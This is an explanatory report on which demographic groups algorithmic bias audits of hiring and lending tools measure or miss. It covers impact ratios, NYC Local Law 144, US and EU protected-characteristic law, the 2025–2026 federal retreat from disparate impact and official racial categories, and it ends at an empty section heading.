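# Which groups algorithmic fairness audits see and which they miss, in hiring and lending

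## What a fairness audit compares, and where groups drop out

A fairness audit, usually called a bias audit in hiring, tests whether an algorithm's decisions favour some groups of people over others. Employers, lenders, software vendors, regulators and academic researchers run these audits, many of them on systems that screen job and loan applications. The auditor sorts people into groups, calculates how often the algorithm favoured members of each group, and compares the rates.

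An audit compares only the groups that the auditor can tell apart and has chosen to compare. A group is visible when an audit reports its outcomes. Visibility can be partial, since an audit may report figures for women and for Black applicants but none for Black women. Across many audits, groups form a rough hierarchy of visibility (a description, not an established technical term), from those that auditors routinely measure to those that nobody measures.

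### How an algorithm screens applicants

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Its guidance *Select Issues* (2023) describes several kinds of hiring software: résumé scanners that look for keywords, chatbots that turn away candidates who lack a set requirement, video tools that rate facial expressions and speech, and tests that give each candidate a "job fit" score.

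The vendor pymetrics is unusually well documented because Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained its records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. Employers sent each applicant to the pymetrics website to play 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics had trained a model to distinguish the game play of at least 50 people already in the job from that of random people in its database. The model scored the applicant's game play between 0 and 1, with scores above 0.5 labeled "recommend" and scores below it "do not recommend".

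The employer then decided whom to interview. Positions averaged 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read them all, so Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection. On average, 41.8% of applications received that label.

A lender's scoring model works in much the same way. It uses data such as income, existing debts and past repayments to estimate the chance that an applicant will repay, then compares the estimate with a cut-off. Applicants above the cut-off get the loan, and a human underwriter may review those close to it. For an auditor, both systems produce the same kind of record, with one row per application and a favourable or unfavourable outcome in each.

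Both kinds of model can produce different results for different groups without using race or sex as an input. The pymetrics games contained no overt demographic information, and the company tried to remove bias from every model it built, but Bommasani and colleagues still found racial disparities in the recommendations.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, a trait such as race, sex, age or disability on which a law forbids discrimination. For example, a bank might set a higher cut-off for women. Disparate impact means harm to a protected group from a neutral rule that lacks adequate justification, whatever the intent. It was known in US credit regulation as the "effects test".

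The second doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disqualified Black applicants and employees at a higher rate than white ones, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court held that the company had broken the law even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

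A bias audit mostly supplies evidence of disparate impact, which is only the first step of a claim, so a large gap between groups does not on its own make a hiring tool unlawful. Under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the complainant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that answer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning one that works equally well with a smaller disparity.

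Federal agencies have been retreating from disparate-impact doctrine. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, argues that liability for effects alone pushes employers into race-based decisions, because they will adjust their practices to even out results across racial groups. One of its examples is New Haven, which discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates did better on it. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated by race. Under the opinion's interpretation, disparate-impact law should cover only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

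In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau went further and removed the effects test from its main credit discrimination rule. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, gives the effective date as 21 July 2026 and adds that courts might not accept the bureau's interpretation. In hiring, National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) says the Justice Department's opinion does not amend Title VII and leaves private and state-law claims alive. Employers therefore still have legal reasons to compare outcomes, but less reason to fear action by a federal agency if they don't.

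### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool recommends, advances or approves. Dividing a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate gives the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

In an EEOC example, 80 white and 40 Black applicants take a personality test scored by an algorithm, and 48 of the white applicants and 12 of the Black applicants advance. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.5.

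Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, employment regulators' preferred term for disparate impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the version in the federal code (EEOC, 2024), a smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates atypical.

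The EEOC called the rule "merely a rule of thumb" and warned that a tool which satisfies it may still be unlawful. Writers on algorithms sometimes mistake the rule for a legal test, as *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) does. Courts have often preferred a significance test, which estimates how easily chance alone could have produced the gap.

The rule's official standing is also weakening. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White House for review. But the industry has long used the 0.8 threshold as a working standard. According to *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), pymetrics checked every model against it before delivery, and the outside team that audited the company in 2020 asked whether pymetrics had implemented the check correctly and whether anything in its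 data or training methods could undermine it.

### A worked example

Suppose that 10,000 people apply through the same screening tool and that they belong to three groups.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 3,000 | 50% | 1.00 |
| B | 3,850 | 1,771 | 46% | 0.92 |
| C | 150 | 54 | 36% | 0.72 |

Group C falls below the four-fifths threshold and group B does not. An auditor who leaves C out, perhaps because 150 people seem too few, publishes two ratios, 1.00 and 0.92, and reports no problem. Readers could not tell from the published figures that C was left out.

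Merging groups has almost the same effect. If the auditor puts B and C into one category, the combined group has 4,000 applicants and 1,825 selections, a rate of 45.6% and an impact ratio of 0.91. The audit now includes the members of C but doesn't report their result separately from B's.

Leaving out a group can also change the other groups' ratios, because every group's rate is divided by the highest one. If the tool had selected 105 members of C, or 70%, the ratios of A and B would be 0.71 and 0.66, both below the threshold, and dropping C would restore them to 1.00 and 0.92. Auditors disagree about which groups' rates may serve as the divisor. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, studied 116 published bias audits of hiring tools and found that 54% contained at least one impact ratio above 1, which cannot happen if the highest rate is the divisor.

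### Other measures, same labels

Researchers have also proposed measures that, unlike selection rates, take into account whether the algorithm judged people correctly. Equal error rates, or "equalized odds", require the algorithm to reject the same share of suitable people in every group, and to accept the same share of unsuitable people. Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. For example, among borrowers with an estimated 90% chance of repaying, about 90% in each group should repay.

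In *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) reduce the many statistical definitions of fairness to essentially three. They warn that none of the three can conclusively show that a system is fair, and that a system can satisfy any one of them and still be blatantly unfair.

All of these measures need group labels, which are recorded or inferred information about which group each person belongs to. Tomar (2025) observes in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* that an audit cannot establish who benefited and who was harmed where labels are missing. If no one had recorded who belonged to group C, switching from selection rates to a more refined measure would not help an audit assess that group. The switch could make the problem worse, because error rates also require data on people's outcomes, and a lender never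 learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

### Where groups drop out

A group can disappear from the comparison at six points, which follow roughly the order in which an auditor works.

1. Legal scope. Auditors tend to measure what a law or regulator requires. The EEOC's guidelines call for records by sex and by race or ethnic group, and they leave age and disability discrimination to other statutes. If the members of C were disabled applicants, an employer could follow the guidelines to the letter and never calculate C's selection rate.

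2. Categories and labels. The group needs a category of its own, and its members need labels that place them in it. The categories in those same guidelines count Pacific Islanders as Asian, which is the merger of B and C in another form. As for labels, about 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race.

3. Group size. Auditors often omit small groups. C makes up 1.5% of the applicants in the example, and New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of certain hiring tools, lets auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group below 2%.

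4. Level of comparison. An auditor can pool many jobs and employers or take each job separately, and can look at race and sex one at a time or in combination. When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the pymetrics recommendations, every racial group's impact ratio exceeded 0.8. When they looked job by job, about 11% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants.

5. Exclusion before the decision. The 10,000 people in the example all reached the algorithm. Someone who never saw the advertisement, or who gave up on the application form, is in neither the numerator nor the denominator of any selection rate.

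6. Failure to act on a finding. Here the auditor does measure the group and publish the result, and nothing follows. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits they studied, all of which employers or vendors had published under the New York law. That law sets no ratio that a tool must reach.

The fifth point is easy to underrate because the missing people leave little trace in the data. *A broader view of discrimination*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas and colleagues, discusses a study of Uber drivers in which women earned 7% less per hour than men. The study attributed the gap to experience, driving speed and choice of location, and found no discrimination by customers or by the algorithm. But participation rates differed between men and women by a factor of 2.7, and the study did not consider whether harassment by passengers had driven women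 off the platform. Its hourly pay data could not have shown whether this had happened, because it covered only people who were still driving.

Some of these omissions are defensible. Six more selections would have raised Group C's selection rate to 40% and its impact ratio to exactly 0.8. An auditor who declines to publish a ratio that so few decisions could change is being careful, and an employer that does not ask applicants about disability may be respecting their privacy.

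A missing measurement also does not show that a group was discriminated against. If nobody had recorded who belonged to C, its selection rate might be 36%, 50% or 70%, and the auditor could not tell which. Gerchick and colleagues make the same point about applicants in the category "Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander". Audits often recorded so few of them that a small number of unlabelled applicants could have moved the group's impact ratio to any value.

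Auditors also cannot reliably infer the results for unmeasured groups from the groups they have measured. In 41% of the ratios below 0.8 that Gerchick and colleagues examined, a group of non-white applicants had the low rate and white applicants had the high one. In the other 59%, the groups with the low and high rates varied from audit to audit, so an auditor with no figures for a group cannot safely assume even whether its rate is the higher or the lower one.

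## Deciding which characteristics the audit must cover

Most auditors take their list of groups from a law. A few laws, of which New York City's Local Law 144 is the best known, require an audit and name the groups to compare. Most laws only forbid discrimination, so an employer or lender tests the characteristics someone could sue over. Under both kinds of law, an audit is unlikely to report results for a characteristic that no law lists.

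### What Local Law 144 requires

The law forbids employers and employment agencies to use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a tool counts if it uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence and "substantially assists or replaces discretionary decision-making" in hiring or promotion. The law covers early screening as well as the final choice, but only for jobs tied to an office in the city.

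The law does not cover software that scans a bank of résumés, contacts potential candidates or invites applications, because only someone who has applied for a specific position counts as a candidate. An audit can therefore satisfy the law without considering who heard about the job.

Under *The Rules of the City of New York*, the auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants instead of the selection rate. The employer must publish a summary that includes the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.

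The city's worked example shows why combinations of sex and race matter. It has 2,571 applicants whose sex and race are known. The impact ratio for women is 0.979 and the lowest ratio for any racial group is 0.84, both above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. When the groups are combined, Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio of 0.789, which is below the threshold. But there are only 17 of them, so few that the auditor could leave that ratio out.

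### Why only sex, race and ethnicity

Local Law 144 ties the audit to the categories in the EEO-1, a report on workers' sex, race and ethnicity that larger employers file with the federal government and that the EEOC has proposed to end. Using these categories was practical because many employers already collected data in that form. Disability would have been harder to add because the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) generally forbids employers to ask about it before they make a job offer.

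Industry lobbying did narrow the law, but the evidence concerns which employers must comply, not which characteristics the audit must cover. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts and analysed 46 comments from the last round of public consultation. Software vendors argued for narrower definitions, more exceptions and more control over the audits. Civil society groups wanted the city to delete the "substantially assist" condition because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the condition, as industry commenters wanted.

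The final wording requires an audit only if the tool's output is the main reason for a decision. An employer that rejects everybody with a low score therefore needs an audit, while another that uses the same software but treats the score as a minor factor may not need one. The definition of machine learning also excludes models whose weights a person set by hand, even if that person chose them in order to discriminate.

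Groves and colleagues note that the audit omits disability, age and religion, but they do not attribute this to lobbying. The audit also omits pregnancy, and its link to the federal report is enough to explain all four omissions. Exempting a tool excludes more groups than shortening the list of characteristics does, because it leaves out every group that applied through the tool.

The city's Human Rights Law covers many more characteristics than its audit law does. It forbids employment discrimination based on age, disability, pregnancy, caregiver status, immigration status and, within limits, a criminal record. Since the audit requirements are only a minimum, an auditor could add any of these, but employers have little reason to pay for that. As one auditor told Groves and colleagues, a published audit can become the basis of a lawsuit, and every extra group adds to that risk.

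### The closed lists of US law

Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* describes the protected class as the organising principle of American anti-discrimination law. A statute names a characteristic and forbids decisions that disadvantage people because of it. Title VII names race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and Congress made clear in 1978 that sex includes pregnancy. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects workers aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) protects disabled people.

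Credit has its own anti-discrimination statutes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) began as a remedy for discrimination against women, and Congress later added other protected groups. These now include people who receive public assistance, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group. A lender may not reject someone merely because part of their income comes from benefits. ECOA also protects people who have exercised their rights under federal consumer credit law. The Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, has a different list of protected groups.

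| Characteristic | Employment (Title VII, ADEA, ADA) | All credit (ECOA) | Home loans (Fair Housing Act) | Local Law 144 audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| National origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only Hispanic or Latino ethnicity |
| Age | 40 and over | Yes | No | No |
| Disability | Yes | No | Yes | No |
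| Marital status | No | Yes | No | No |
| Having children | No | No | Yes | No |
| Public assistance | No | Yes | No | No |

The law does not protect all listed characteristics equally. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the ADEA in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), but an employer can defeat one by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring such claims. The ADA offers more protection because it forbids tests that screen out even one disabled person, unless the test is job-related and necessary to the business. A complainant may therefore not need group statistics.

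*Mobley v. Workday* involves several of these statutes. Derek Mobley is Black, over 40 and disabled. He applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's screening software and got none of them. The court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, and his disparate-impact claims were still pending when Swisher wrote. An audit that did only what Local Law 144 requires would report how the software treated Black men, but would give no figures for older or disabled applicants.

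### Open lists

Some laws can cover groups that their drafters did not think of. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights lists sex, race, language, property, birth and other grounds, and adds "other status". Courts have applied those words to disability, sexual orientation and immigration status. In *RJM*, a 2008 case about a disability benefit, the UK's House of Lords accepted that homelessness was also a status, though it found that the government could justify the rule in dispute.

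Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights has limited reach in hiring and lending. It applies only where another Convention right is involved, and it binds states, so a rejected applicant cannot invoke it directly against a private employer. EU employment law is closer to the American model, with a closed list of protected characteristics: sex, race or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. In *Kaltoft* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice declined to add obesity, although it accepted that obesity can be a disability in some cases.

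An open list of protected characteristics lets a court recognise a group after someone complains, but it is much less useful to an auditor, who has to decide beforehand which groups' selection rates to calculate. A legislature that wants routine measurement therefore has to name some groups, even if its general ban on discrimination is open-ended.

### People whom most lists omit

No federal employment statute prohibits discrimination against people for being poor. In lending, ECOA protects applicants who receive public assistance but not low-paid workers who receive none. There is a good reason for that gap, because lenders have to judge whether an applicant can repay, and that depends largely on income. A ban on disadvantaging low-income applicants would defeat much of the purpose of a credit score. That reason does not apply to hiring, yet hiring models can use commute distance and employment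 gaps, both of which may count against poorer candidates.

People with criminal records had some indirect protection under 2012 EEOC guidance, which treated blanket bans on applicants with convictions as a possible source of disparate impact by race. The commission voted in October 2026 to rescind that guidance (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Even under the old guidance, the relevant comparison was between racial groups, so a white applicant with a conviction would have gained little from it. An audit that followed it could have passed a tool that rejected everyone with a record, if records were spread evenly across races. New York State and New York City avoid this problem by restricting the use of convictions directly.

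The federal lists of protected characteristics do not include homelessness. The District of Columbia has added it to its Human Rights Act, which is unusual in the United States.

Migrants have partial protection. Title VII covers national origin, but the Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973) that this does not include citizenship. A separate immigration statute forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship status, but it protects only citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and some permanent residents, not workers on temporary visas. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, lets lenders consider immigration status when they assess their chances of recovering a loan.

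The law on caste is unsettled. Seattle banned caste discrimination by name in 2023. California's legislature passed a similar bill that year, but the governor vetoed it, saying that existing bans on ancestry and religious discrimination already covered caste. In Britain, a 2014 employment tribunal ruling suggests that caste can fall within "ethnic origins", and the government relied on that ruling instead of legislating. If the governor and the tribunal are right, caste is already a protected characteristic in both places. Even so, an audit that used standard racial categories would put Dalit and Brahmin applicants in the same "Asian" row.

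### Groups that only an algorithm forms

People generally know that they belong to the groups above, but a machine learning model can also sort people into groups that nobody has named. As Swisher explains, the model finds patterns in its training data and draws a boundary between likely successes and likely failures. The boundary may depend on hundreds of features, such as word choice in an application, and the people on the wrong side of it may have nothing else in common.

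A group that an algorithm creates sometimes closely matches a protected one, and the model is then using a proxy variable or a combination of them. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), by the Oxford legal scholar Sandra Wachter, considers groups that do not match, such as dog owners and video gamers, and argues that neither North American nor European law protects them. Anti-discrimination law has often focused on traits that people cannot change. Wachter argues that membership in an algorithmic group can be just as hard to change, even if every feature behind it is trivial, because members cannot see the criteria, the criteria may shift without notice, and the category may not correspond to any concept that a person could understand and act on.

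Adding these groups to a closed list would not work, since they have no names and may disappear when the vendor retrains the model. An open list is more promising, but European judges look for an identifiable characteristic, and a rejected applicant would struggle to point to one. If the group consists of the people to whom the model gives low scores, its selection rate is low by definition, so a bias audit's impact ratio cannot show whether the scores were fair. A law could instead regulate the criteria, for example by requiring employers to show that each one bears on the job, which would help groups such as dog owners without requiring anyone to count their members.

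Swisher proposes a test for the other case, in which the algorithmic group overlaps with a protected one. It uses mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another:

I(C;G) = Σ p(c,g) log₂ [ p(c,g) ÷ ( p(c) p(g) ) ]

Here C is the algorithm's classification, G is the protected characteristic, and the sum runs over every combination of the two. The result is zero if someone's classification reveals nothing about their group. Swisher would presume discrimination if the result exceeded a set threshold. A complainant would not have to isolate the feature that caused the disparity, which may be impossible when a model combines a hundred features.

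The threshold would be hard to set because a large disparity in selection can look small when measured as mutual information. In the EEOC's personality-test example, the impact ratio was 0.5, but the mutual information between race and the result is only about 0.06 bits. A classification that revealed race exactly would score 0.92 bits.

Small groups fare worse because their highest possible score is lower. Group C in the earlier worked example made up 1.5% of applicants, and even a classification that picked out every member would score no more than 0.11 bits, so a threshold above that would never protect them. Lawmakers could correct for this by dividing each score by the highest score possible for the group, but they would still need group labels, and the test would still not cover Wachter's dog owners.

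### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Since April 2025, the federal government has been reducing the protection that listed groups can expect. Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules, guidance and enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed its change to Regulation B in November 2025 and published the final rule on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July. It adopted the rule as proposed despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

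The Justice Department's opinion on Title VII, which the EEOC's chair had requested, followed on 9 June. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that in August the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race.

The government argues that equal protection entitles each person to the same treatment but does not entitle groups to the same results. On this view, an employer that evens out results to avoid a lawsuit denies some applicants equal treatment, because the easiest way to even out results is to consider the race of the people who will pass when choosing tests and cut-offs. In *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Knappenberger (2026) quotes the opinion as calling the EEOC's approach a "qualified racial-proportionality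 mandate".

New York's audits lend this some support. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but nine of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target they had to address for their clients. Their accounts are evidence of pressure to reach a number, but not that anyone reached it by treating applicants differently by race.

The opinion would keep disparate impact in a weaker form. An employer would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Tests and background checks would count as job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary. A complainant would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and offer an alternative that served the employer equally well.

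On credit, the CFPB relies on the wording of the statutes. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and the ADEA because both contain phrases about effects, such as "otherwise adversely affect". But ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic, which the bureau reads as referring to the lender's reasons. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), written by lawyers who advise lenders, argues that firms faced scrutiny when they had neither intended to discriminate nor broken a clearly defined rule, and that they can now use advanced models with more confidence.

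### The replies

Critics of the Title VII opinion argue first that Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. In July, a group of former EEOC leaders called the opinion "legally flawed" and warned that it could mislead employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. The 1991 text also weakens the claim that the law demands proportional results, because employers can raise the business-necessity defence whatever the impact ratio. Choosing the better of two tests before anyone sits them is different from discarding a test because of who passed, as New Haven did. But defending a test in court is expensive, so some of the pressure the government describes is real.

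Another reply, specific to algorithms, is that a model has no intentions and its developers may not know which patterns it has learned. If the law required a likelihood of intentional discrimination, a tool could reject one group at twice the rate of another and a complainant could still have no intent to prove. Complainants would also find it especially hard to prove causation, as the opinion demands, where many features act together. The 1991 law addresses a similar problem by letting a complainant treat inseparable parts of a decision process as a single practice.

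On credit, NCLC answers that Congress modelled ECOA on the Supreme Court's approach in *Griggs*, that Regulation B included the effects test from 1977, and that Congress amended the statute several times without objecting. The history supports the critics' position more clearly than the text does. ECOA lacks Title VII's phrase "otherwise adversely affect", and one federal appeals court has noted this difference without deciding what follows from it. No appeals court has definitively ruled out disparate-impact claims under ECOA, but no modern ruling has clearly allowed them in all contexts.

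### What survives

Private claims under Title VII continue because the Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts. Lawyers disagree about which agencies it binds. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding on all agencies, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* holds that it binds only the EEOC.

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages and other loans secured on a home, under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling. The housing department has proposed repealing its own disparate-impact regulation, but that would not overturn the ruling. The CFPB's change therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business lending.

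The bureau's reading of ECOA also matters more for some groups than for others, because the Fair Housing Act does not list age, marital status or public assistance. Unless the courts reject that reading, people on benefits have lost the bureau's support for disparate-impact claims over every kind of loan, including mortgages.

State law fills part of the gap. California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have strong statutes, and some states protect more characteristics than ECOA does. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

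Two lawsuits seek to undo the Regulation B changes. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., but did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in federal court in Boston on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling by early December 2026.

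The Supreme Court may change the law by another route. In October it agreed to hear a case about admissions to four selective middle schools in Maryland, where parents allege that a race-neutral policy was designed to disadvantage Asian American children. The lower courts dismissed the case because those children were not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants, a comparison close to the one a bias audit makes. Balingit (2026) explains in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* that the justices will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. If the parents win, a group could bring such a claim even where its selection rate looks normal.

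Audits remain lawful. The CFPB has signalled that lenders may keep monitoring outcomes by group, and consultants quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) advise employers to keep collecting data, though they have a financial interest because they sell such analyses. They also report fewer new clients for broad audits in recent years and more interest in how practices affect white men, a group that the EEOC's chair has encouraged to sue over diversity programmes. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that enforcement priorities can change which groups employers measure even when the list of protected characteristics stays the same.

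### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classes software for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers of this software will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination forbidden by EU law. The Act does not set a minimum impact ratio or list the groups to compare, so the choice of groups depends on other legislation.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include most hiring and credit tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Guides that give August 2026 as the starting date are outdated.

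For hiring, the relevant groups are those on the closed list in EU employment law. For loans, the older directives cover only sex and racial or ethnic origin. A newer Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, forbids discrimination in the conditions for obtaining credit on any ground in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. That list is open and includes property and social origin. The directive protects only consumers who are legally resident in the EU, which excludes migrants without legal status.

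## Choosing categories and collecting group labels

To compare applicants by race, an auditor needs a list of racial categories and a label for each applicant. In the United States, auditors of hiring tools rarely draw up their own list. Most use the categories of the EEO-1, the federal workforce report, and many would probably do so even if New York City's Local Law 144 did not require it.

Official categories save the cost of collecting new data and make audits comparable with each other and with government labour statistics. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) lists comparability across federal datasets as an aim of the standard that sets these categories. Judges and regulators will also recognise the groups, whereas an auditor who devised new ones could be accused of picking them to get a convenient result.

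### How the racial categories developed

The EEOC introduced the EEO-1 in 1966 and required employers to count four minority groups, which the form called "Negro", "Oriental", "American Indian" and "Spanish American". The agency originally told employers to classify workers by appearance and discouraged them from asking, according to its proposal to end the EEO-1 (EEOC, 2026). People with origins in India or Southeast Asia fell outside all four groups, and in the early 1970s the agency's reports for governments and schools counted them as white.

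In 1977 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets standards for federal statistics, issued Directive 15, a common list of four races and a separate Hispanic ethnicity. It counted people with Indian or Southeast Asian origins as "Asian or Pacific Islander" and people with Middle Eastern or North African origins as white. In 1997 OMB separated Pacific Islanders from Asians and let people choose more than one race. In 2005 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission announced that employers should preferably let workers report their own race and ethnicity, and it added a category for people of two or more races.

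The EEO-1 now has seven race and ethnicity categories: Hispanic or Latino, white, Black or African American, Asian, Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and two or more races. Recruitment software typically offers applicants the same choices in a voluntary questionnaire, which employers are supposed to keep from the people who make hiring decisions. The answers become the group labels in a bias audit. Because the list has no Middle Eastern or North African category, an applicant whose family is from Cairo usually appears in the audit as white.

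### The stalled Middle Eastern and North African category

OMB (2024) revised Directive 15 to replace the separate questions on race and Hispanic ethnicity with one question that allows several answers, and to make "Middle Eastern or North African" (MENA) a category separate from white.

The revision remains in effect, but agencies have little reason to hurry. OMB (2025) moved the compliance deadline from March to September 2029, and OMB (2026) gave agencies, including the EEOC, until 28 March 2027 to submit their plans. Some agencies have already changed their surveys, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). However, the Census Bureau stopped working on changes to its largest survey in May, and a White House official said last year that the administration was reconsidering the revision. In September the administration proposed dropping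 race and ethnicity from the 2030 census, although Congress will make the final decision.

The EEO-1 still uses the older categories, so a Local Law 144 audit needs no MENA row. Even if an auditor added one, its result might not be published. Meguerditchian (2026), in *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, estimates the group at 3.1 to 5.2 million people, or roughly 1% to 1.5% of the US population, depending on how one counts ancestry, race and language. In an applicant pool that resembled the country, the group would fall below the 2% at which New York starts requiring an impact ratio.

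### What a broad category hides

Mortgage data is detailed enough to show differences within a racial category. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), lenders report applicants' race and the outcome of each application. Since 2018, Asian applicants have been able to specify whether they are Asian Indian, Chinese, Filipino, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese or of another Asian origin. The CFPB's *Asian American and Pacific Islanders in the Mortgage Market* (2021) used this detail and found substantial differences between subgroups that were not visible in the combined figures.

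An example with invented figures shows how that can happen:

| Applicants | Number | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4,000 | 3,520 | 88% |
| Asian, larger subgroup | 900 | 810 | 90% |
| Asian, smaller subgroup | 100 | 65 | 65% |
| All Asian | 1,000 | 875 | 87.5% |

With a single Asian category, the impact ratio is 0.99, and the lender appears to treat Asian applicants and the comparison group alike. When the subgroups are separated, the smaller one's approval rate is 0.72 times the larger one's. This gap doesn't show in the combined ratio because nine out of ten Asian applicants belong to the subgroup with the higher approval rate.

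Splitting a category makes each group smaller. The smaller subgroup's 65% is based on only 100 people, so the result needs careful interpretation. But small samples don't justify discarding the detail during data collection, because an auditor can merge subgroups later but cannot recover a distinction that nobody recorded.

The EEO-1 counts only men and women. For several years employers could mention non-binary employees in a comment field, but the EEOC removed that option in 2025. Auditors have seldom added a non-binary category themselves. Gerchick and colleagues report that nearly every New York audit they reviewed published results only for the categories the law requires. A non-binary applicant who answers truthfully may therefore be counted among people whose sex is "unknown".

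The EEO-1 does not include disability. In 1990, Congress gave the EEOC power to require reports under the Americans with Disabilities Act, but the EEOC has never used it. The main source of disability labels is a form that federal contractors have had to give applicants. The form lists conditions as different as blindness, diabetes, autism and depression, but has a single "yes" answer for all of them. In 2025, the Labor Department proposed to stop requiring the form.

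A single disability checkbox can hide the complete exclusion of one group. Suppose a screening game selects 50% of non-disabled applicants and 50% of disabled applicants who aren't blind, but blind people cannot play it. If 10 of 100 disabled applicants are blind, the game selects 45 of the other 90 and none of those 10. The disabled group's selection rate is 45% and its impact ratio is 0.9, which satisfies the four-fifths rule.

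Forms use a single box for disability because a person may be willing to disclose that they have a disability but not which one, and an employer has no general need for a medical history. For disabled applicants, asking whether each person can use the test may be more useful than adding categories.

### What a racial label measures

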